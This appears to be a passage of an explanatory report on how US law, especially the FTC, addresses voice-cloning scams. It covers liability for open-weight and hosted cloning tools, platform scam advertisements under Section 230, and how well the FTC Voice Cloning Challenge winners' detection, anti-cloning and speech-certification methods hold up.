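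A tool sold for prank calls is much harder to classify. It is meant to fool the listener, so it fits Atleson's phrase "effectively designed to deceive". But the maker could use the Rytr order's reasoning to argue that entertainment is a legitimate use and that a prank costs nobody any money. The FTC would then still have to prove that the maker had reason to know a scammer was among its users. That would be easier to prove against a seller who boasts that relatives "will never know" than against one who offers comic voices, but neither the post nor the order defines where liability begins.

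### An open-weight model

A developer might post the files of a capable cloning model for anyone to download, under a licence that forbids fraud but that the developer has no means of enforcing. The test in the Rytr order is whether a supplier had reason to know what "the person to whom the product or service was supplied" would do with it, and for most downloads the developer can't name that person.

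The model also has legitimate uses, so it isn't inherently deceptive. The Telemarketing Sales Rule does not help the FTC, since a developer can hardly be said to have deliberately avoided learning about a telemarketer it has never dealt with. An unfairness claim is possible in theory, but the FTC would have to prove that releasing the files was likely to cause substantial injury and that the harm outweighed the benefits to other users, including researchers and patients losing their voices. Such a case would be hard to win, and the agency has cited none against the developer of a cloning model.

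The FTC probably can't reach this developer for an ordinary release. That is an inference, but a fairly safe one under the present commissioners. The answer could change if the developer did more than publish a general model. Someone who releases a ready-made clone of a real tax official's voice, with sample scripts about unpaid tax, has supplied something close to the inherently deceptive product in the old cases. A developer that gives technical help to a buyer it knows to be a scammer has a customer and knows about the fraud. A company that runs somebody else's open model on its own servers is offering a hosted tool, and has the duties that come with being able to see its users.

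The FTC has published little on the difference between open and closed tools. In July 2024, staff in its Office of Technology published "On Open-Weights Foundation Models", a statement largely about what such models could do for competition and innovation. It set no standard for when a developer is responsible for misuse. *Wired* reported in October 2025 that the FTC had removed the statement from its website. The removal is weak evidence that the FTC is hostile to open models, because the AI Action Plan that the agency follows encourages them.

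The Rytr order and the Telemarketing Sales Rule do not distinguish open from hosted tools, and neither did § 461.5. The closest thing to a distinction is Atleson's 2023 advice that safeguards should not be features other people can remove. Taken literally, that advice is very hard on open-weight developers, because their users can often remove a watermark or a consent check. But it was never law, and the FTC's later reasoning has moved away from it. In practice, a company that keeps control of its tool, and so can learn about fraud, carries more legal risk than one that gives control away.

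### The 2026 proposals on AI accuracy and scam advertisements

The FTC's proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) addresses companies that market AI systems, but it concerns a different kind of deception from impersonation. The agency took comments on it until 31 July. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) explains the FTC's theory that users expect accurate and objective answers, so a company may deceive them if it secretly steers the answers towards an ideological or other goal. BCLP's *Ctrl + Alt + Deceive* (2026) notes that the draft relies on disclosure and does not ban steering outright.

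The proposal protects the tool's own user. In a cloned-voice scam, the user gets exactly the audio he asked for and uses it to deceive someone else over the phone. The enforcement cases that the statement cites don't address this harm either. They involved companies' deceptive claims about AI, as the media advocacy group Free Press (2026) pointed out.

The FTC's new interest in intermediaries is in online platforms rather than toolmakers. On 24 September 2026 the FTC (2026) announced that it was considering whether to update the Impersonation Rule to address platforms' role in promoting scams. According to MediaPost's *FTC Considers Requiring Online Ad Platforms Combat Fake Ads* (2026), the notice names search engines, social media and "other digital marketplace platforms" that profit from optimising advertisements for third parties, legitimate or not. To optimise an advertisement, a platform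 uses software to predict who is most likely to respond and shows it to them. When the advertiser is an impostor, the same software finds the people most likely to fall for the scam. The FTC complains in the notice that tech companies "internalize the revenue but externalize the risk", as quoted in Law360's *FTC Eyes Tech Cos.' Profits In Fight Against Online Scam Ads*.

This is an advance notice, the earliest formal stage of an FTC rulemaking. The announcement included no specific changes to the Rule, according to Newsroom America's *FTC Seeks Public Comment on Updating Impersonation Rule to Address Platforms' Role* (2026), and the agency may take some other action instead. The original Rule took a little over two years to go from advance notice to publication. At that pace, a provision on platforms would be published in late 2028.

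The notice covers the business of optimising advertisements, so a company that only sells cloned speech appears to fall outside it, whether it hosts its model or gives away the model files. A platform that offered advertisers an AI voice generator would be covered for how it placed the advertisements, though perhaps not for generating the voice. The notice also appears not to cover family-emergency calls, which normally involve no advertisement.

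The move is still striking for the agency that cleared Rytr. The argument that a company should answer for a fraud it profits from and could prevent is close to Khan's argument for § 461.5. Ferguson's FTC could reply that an advertising platform does more than supply a tool, because it chooses who sees the scam.

### The dispute over Section 230 and platforms

Platforms will argue that Section 230 protects them, since the advertisers wrote the advertisements. TechFreedom's *FTC’s Platform Liability Rule Violates Section 230* summarises the objections the think tank filed on 30 November 2026. According to TechFreedom, the FTC claims that the law protects only "passive" hosting, not curating, recommending or promoting other people's posts.

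The FTC's argument starts from *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court recognised that a platform engages in its own speech when it selects and arranges other people's posts. Later that year, in *Anderson v. TikTok*, a federal appeals court applied that idea to Section 230. It reasoned that if a recommendation is the platform's own speech, it isn't content supplied by someone else, and Section 230 does not cover it.

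TechFreedom replies that *Moody* supports the opposite conclusion. It argues that publishers have always chosen what to promote, so recommending posts is part of the publishing that Section 230 protects. The statute's definitions also mention services that pick, filter and organise material, which is hard to reconcile with a reading that protects only passive hosting. TechFreedom counts only one appellate decision supporting the FTC. Several free-speech scholars, civil-liberties organisations and trade associations joined its comment. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance had sent the agency a similar warning on 17 November, according to a Targeted News Service listing.

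TechFreedom has the stronger argument on the statute's wording and on precedent. Its claim that the Supreme Court declined to adopt similar theories in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023) is less convincing, because the Court decided that case without interpreting Section 230. TechFreedom also warns that even the biggest platforms would go under if people could sue them for recommendations, but a rule limited to paid advertisements would be narrower than that. The worry is that the FTC's reading, if a court accepted it, would extend beyond advertisements. Courts no longer defer to an agency's interpretation of an unclear statute, so the FTC would have to persuade the judges.

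If it did persuade them, makers of hosted cloning tools would also have reason to worry. A service that generates speech is even less of a passive host than one that recommends a video, so it would have a harder time invoking Section 230 in a Section 5 case. The FTC would still have to prove its case. Under the Rytr order's reasoning, that would include showing that the maker had reason to know which customer was the scammer.

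## The Voice Cloning Challenge and what its winners can do

The FTC has also looked for ways to stop cloned-voice scams without suing anyone. On 16 November 2023 it announced the Voice Cloning Challenge, a public contest for ideas to protect people from harmful uses of voice cloning. Of the four winning entries, two detect synthetic speech, one distorts recordings so that they are hard to clone, and one certifies that a human spoke.

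None of the four winning entries depends on help from the company that made the cloning tool, which is an advantage against open-weight tools. But somebody else, such as a phone maker or a social-media company, has to adopt each defence, and tests since 2023 have exposed weaknesses in all three approaches.

### Rules, judges and prizes

The contest accepted entries from 2 to 12 January 2024. Each entry had to address at least one of three points at which someone could intervene:

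- Prevention or authentication, which limits unauthorised cloning or establishes that a voice is genuine before anyone relies on it
- Real-time detection, which catches a cloned voice during a call
- Post-use evaluation, which checks a voicemail or other recording afterwards

Under the FTC's official rules, an entry could earn up to 50 points for how well it worked and how practical it was to deploy, up to 30 for resilience as cloning improved, and up to 20 for putting the burden on companies rather than consumers. An entry that scored zero on any of these three criteria could not win.

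FTC staff chose up to 20 finalists from one-page abstracts and short videos. The finalists' explanations, of up to ten pages, then went to three outside judges: Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton; Britt Paris, who studies information systems at Rutgers; and Beau Woods, a security specialist. The rules asked for evidence but allowed entries that were still only concepts, so an idea could win without having been shown to work.

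The rules provided for a top prize of $25,000 and several smaller ones. On 8 April 2024 the FTC instead named three joint winners, who split $35,000, or about $11,700 each. Organisations with ten or more people were eligible only for a recognition award, which went to Pindrop Security.

### Detecting a clone during the call

OmniSpeech, a small company in Maryland, won with AI Detect, software that looks for subtle differences between human and synthetic speech. The company intended it for consumer and business apps and devices.

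Pindrop's entry does a similar job on live calls. Pindrop says the software analyzes a call in two-second chunks, computes a "liveness" score that estimates whether a live person is speaking, and flags the audio if the score falls below a set threshold. Biometric Update's *Pindrop, Veridas raise biometric defenses against voice fraud* reports that it handles both ordinary phone audio and higher-quality digital calls.

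Whoever handles the audio at the receiving end has to adopt a detector, be it a bank's call centre, a phone company, a phone maker or a video-calling service. A bank that buys one can protect its accounts from callers who clone its customers' voices. That doesn't protect Daniel's grandmother unless her own phone or phone company runs a detector too.

Detectors can work against open-weight tools because they examine only the sound, but their accuracy depends on the model that produced it. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), a study of 138 speech generators, a software detector was right 94.5% of the time overall. Its accuracy fell to 83.7% on the type of model that dominates open-source cloning, which generates speech piece by piece, much as a chatbot generates text.

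Even so, the software did far better than people. The study's 1,768 participants recognised 71.2% of the fakes, about the same as in a 2021 test, but they were more suspicious of real voices, correctly accepting only 64.1% of the genuine recordings, down from 72.7%.

### Detectors on real-world recordings

Detectors do much worse outside the laboratory. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) collected 56.5 hours of audio that people had flagged as possibly fake during 2024, on social media or through TrueMedia.org, a free detection service. AUC measures how reliably a detector ranks fakes above genuine recordings, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The AUC of open-source audio detectors was 48% lower on this audio than on older test sets.

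The best commercial audio detector was 89% accurate, and even that figure may overstate its accuracy. When Chandra and colleagues couldn't trace a recording to its source, they labelled it fake only if it had audible signs of fakery and at least two commercial detectors agreed. Pindrop was among the companies that took part, but contracts prevented the researchers from publishing results by name.

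*Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), a report on a commercial detector, summarises other tests in which detectors did poorly. Eleven academic detectors had error rates of 40% to 50% on social-media fakes in 14 languages, where random guessing would give 50%. Detectors did about as badly on speech that researchers had played through a loudspeaker and re-recorded.

Newer commercial products have done much better on a cleaner test. Podonos runs a leaderboard with 4,524 short English clips, half of them genuine and half made by about 25 speech generators, including open-weight ones. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (Selvarajan, Verma and Singh, 2026) describes the results of 29 October 2026. All three writers work for Neural Defend, whose two models came first with three errors each, though Podonos did the scoring and kept the answers private.

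Pindrop came 13th of 28 systems, with 95.05% accuracy. It wrongly flagged 6.2% of the genuine clips and missed 3.7% of the fakes. Nine of the 11 detectors that anyone can download scored between 48% and 63%, so a family could not just rely on a free one. AI Detect was not among the 28.

The genuine clips came from public collections of people reading aloud, which is very different from a frightened relative speaking on a bad line. Podonos has also prepared versions of the clips that imitate phone connections. Results for those versions would be much more relevant to bail calls, but according to Selvarajan and colleagues, Podonos had not yet published any.

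### False alarms when clones are rare

Even if a detector is right 95% of the time, nearly all of its alarms can be false. Suppose that a phone company screens one million calls, that 100 of them (one in 10,000) use a cloned voice, and that Pindrop's error rates on the leaderboard hold for whole calls. Nobody knows the true share of calls that use a cloned voice.

The detector would catch about 96 of the 100 clones. It would also flag 6.2% of the 999,900 genuine calls, which is about 62,000 false alarms. Only one alarm in roughly 645 would be correct. In general, if *p* is the share of cloned calls, *m* the share of clones missed and *f* the share of genuine calls flagged, the share of correct alarms is

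*p*(1 − *m*) / [*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*].

When *p* is tiny, *f* matters far more than *m*. The table repeats the calculation for Neural Defend's detector, which flagged 0.1% of genuine clips and missed almost no fakes. It also includes a case where one call in 100 is cloned, as might happen if a bank checked only calls that already looked suspicious.

| Cloned calls | Detector | Clones caught per million calls | False alarms per million calls | Share of alarms that are correct |
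| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10,000 | Pindrop | 96 | 62,000 | 0.16% |
| 1 in 10,000 | Neural Defend | About 100 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | Pindrop | 9,630 | 61,400 | 14% |
| 1 in 100 | Neural Defend | About 10,000 | 990 | 91% |

A bank can tolerate a fair number of false alarms, because its staff can ask a flagged caller another security question. A grandmother who gets five calls a day would see about two false warnings a week at Pindrop's rate, and would probably soon ignore them. At Neural Defend's rate she would see about two a year, which is tolerable if the rate is the same on real phone lines.

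These figures are rough. Software that checks a call every two seconds has many chances to raise a false alarm, although it can combine its scores before deciding. A company can also adjust the threshold to get fewer false alarms, but the software will then miss more clones. No setting can distinguish fraudulent synthetic speech from legitimate uses, so even a detector that worked perfectly would flag a patient with ALS who speaks through a clone of his own voice.

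### Spoiling a recording before anyone clones it

Ning Zhang, a computer scientist at Washington University in St. Louis, was one of the winners with DeFake, which protects a recording before a scammer can clone it. Cloning software typically reduces a recording to numbers that describe the speaker's voice, then generates new speech to match them. DeFake adds small distortions to the recording that change those numbers. People who know the speaker still recognize the voice in the recording, but a clone made from it should sound like somebody else.

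Individuals could apply the distortions with an app, but Zhang wrote in his contest abstract, *DeFake*, that the social-media and streaming companies that publish the audio were better placed to do it.

Yu, Zhai and Zhang (2023) tested the idea in *AntiFake*. They used five cloning tools and recordings of 100 speakers to make 60,000 fake clips, then selected 600 that sounded like the real speaker and fooled a voice-verification system, the kind of software a bank might use to recognise customers. When they protected the original recordings, at least 98.5% of the clones made from them failed verification. Listeners rated these clones about 4.9 out of 5 on average for how unlike the real speaker they sounded.

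However, the clips averaged only about three to six seconds, and protecting one took more than three minutes on a powerful graphics card. A platform that handles huge numbers of uploads would need something much faster.

How well the distortions worked also depended on the cloning tool. Yu and colleagues designed them against four of the components that turn a voice into numbers. Distortions designed against only one component could stop every clone from one tool but only about 1% from another. Those designed against all four worked well on the tools of 2023, including a commercial one whose workings the researchers couldn't see. They warned that future tools might work differently, and that better ways of cleaning the audio might appear.

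Both problems had appeared by 2025. *De-AntiFake* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested AntiFake and two other protections against six cloning systems. On average, about 16% of clones made from AntiFake-protected recordings passed voice verification. With two newer open models that the researchers had not tuned the protection for, between 33% and 46% passed. When the researchers cleaned the recordings before cloning, the share that passed across the six systems rose to between 66% and 76%.

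Fan and colleagues found that clones from cleaned recordings scored almost as high for naturalness as clones from untouched ones. This contradicts Zhang's abstract, which claimed that filtering strong enough to defeat DeFake would also ruin the recording for cloning. Other researchers agree that the early protections were weak. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSpeech*, wrote that existing defences could not effectively prevent misuse, and proposed a stronger distortion. *SceneGuard* (2025) describes inaudible distortions as fragile under ordinary audio processing and uses audible background noise instead.

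DeFake is therefore more a nuisance than a barrier to a scammer with an open-weight tool, who can switch models and keep trying. He may not even need to, because a few seconds of unprotected speech from an old video are enough to clone a voice. DeFake might still stop a careless scammer who uses the first clip he finds.

### Proving that a person spoke

OriginStory, from a team led by Visar Berisha of Arizona State University, certifies genuine speech rather than detecting fakes. While someone talks, sensors in the device record both the sound and physical signals from the throat and mouth. If the two match, the device adds a watermark to the audio as proof that a living person produced it. According to ASU News' *ASU researchers develop special microphone to verify human speech* (2024), a listener could then see the watermark.

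This requires more of companies than the other three entries do. Device makers would have to build in the system, and phone networks and calling apps would have to carry the mark intact and display it. But it would not matter whether the scammer used a hosted or open-weight tool, because computer-generated speech does not come from a human throat and so gets no mark.

Until most genuine calls carry the mark, though, the grandmother can't conclude anything from a missing one. The mark also shows only that a human spoke, not which human. A scammer who imitated Daniel or posed as the sergeant in his own voice would still get a valid mark.

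Watermarks can also interfere with detectors. In *The Watermark Shortcut* (2026), watermarking genuine English speech raised a commercial detector's false-alarm rate from about 4% to 13%, probably because many of the fakes used to train the detector carried watermarks, so it had learned to treat a watermark as a sign of fakery. One of the watermarks tested did not have this effect. A phone that used both OriginStory and a detector might therefore flag callers it had just certified, unless the two companies planned for this.

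### What the FTC concluded

The FTC's Office of Technology published a blog post, *Approaches to Address AI-enabled Voice Cloning* (2024), on the day the agency named the winners. Staff wrote that there was "still no silver bullet". They noted that fraudsters can remove or alter watermarks and will keep adapting to detectors. They were especially concerned that a bank or hospital might accept a cloned voice as authentic.

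The staff wanted companies to act before a call reaches the consumer. They called on phone makers, telecom companies, and video and messaging services to verify callers, so that a patient, for example, could know a call really came from her doctor's device. They also warned that AI companies that released tools without guardrails "may be held liable for assisting and facilitating illegal activity in certain circumstances". Outside telemarketing, that warning went beyond the FTC's powers.

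In July 2024 the FTC described the contest to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone networks and had asked what other agencies were doing about AI and unwanted calls. *Comment of the Federal Trade Commission* (2024) repeated that there was no single solution. It cited the proposal to hold suppliers of tools liable, which the FTC dropped five months later, but proposed no new duties for phone companies. The FTC hoped the winners would reach the market, as some winners of its earlier contests against robocalls had.

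### The winning projects by 2026

AI Detect has come closest to fulfilling that hope. Biometric Update's *OmniSpeech targets voice deepfake detection market with Zoom integration* reports that the software is available in Zoom's app marketplace, and that other companies can build it into their products. A user presses a button during a meeting, and the software marks each voice red for fake, green for probably human or yellow for uncertain. OmniSpeech was still looking for seed funding in early 2026.

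Pindrop was already an established business when it won. In 2024, Biometric Update reported that the broadcaster NPR had tested several detectors and found only Pindrop's effective. By October 2026, twelve systems ranked above it on the Podonos leaderboard.

OriginStory is still developing its hardware, according to RedTech's *Proving what's authentic for the human ear*. The design now puts a radar sensor beside the microphone to detect movement in the lungs and vocal folds. The winning entry had relied on sensors already in many devices, so adoption looks harder than it did in 2024. The team expects the technology to reach microphones, headsets and laptops first, and phones only "eventually".

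DeFake remains a research project. The technology-transfer office at Washington University in St. Louis advertised the method in February 2025 (*AntiFake* (2025)), and the laboratory has put its code online. There is no sign that a large platform uses the method on uploads.

A grandmother is unlikely to have any of these tools running on her phone when "Daniel" calls from jail. When the FTC launched the contest, it wrote that a lack of viable ideas should prompt policymakers to consider stricter limits on voice cloning. For family-emergency scams, the contest came close to producing no viable ideas.
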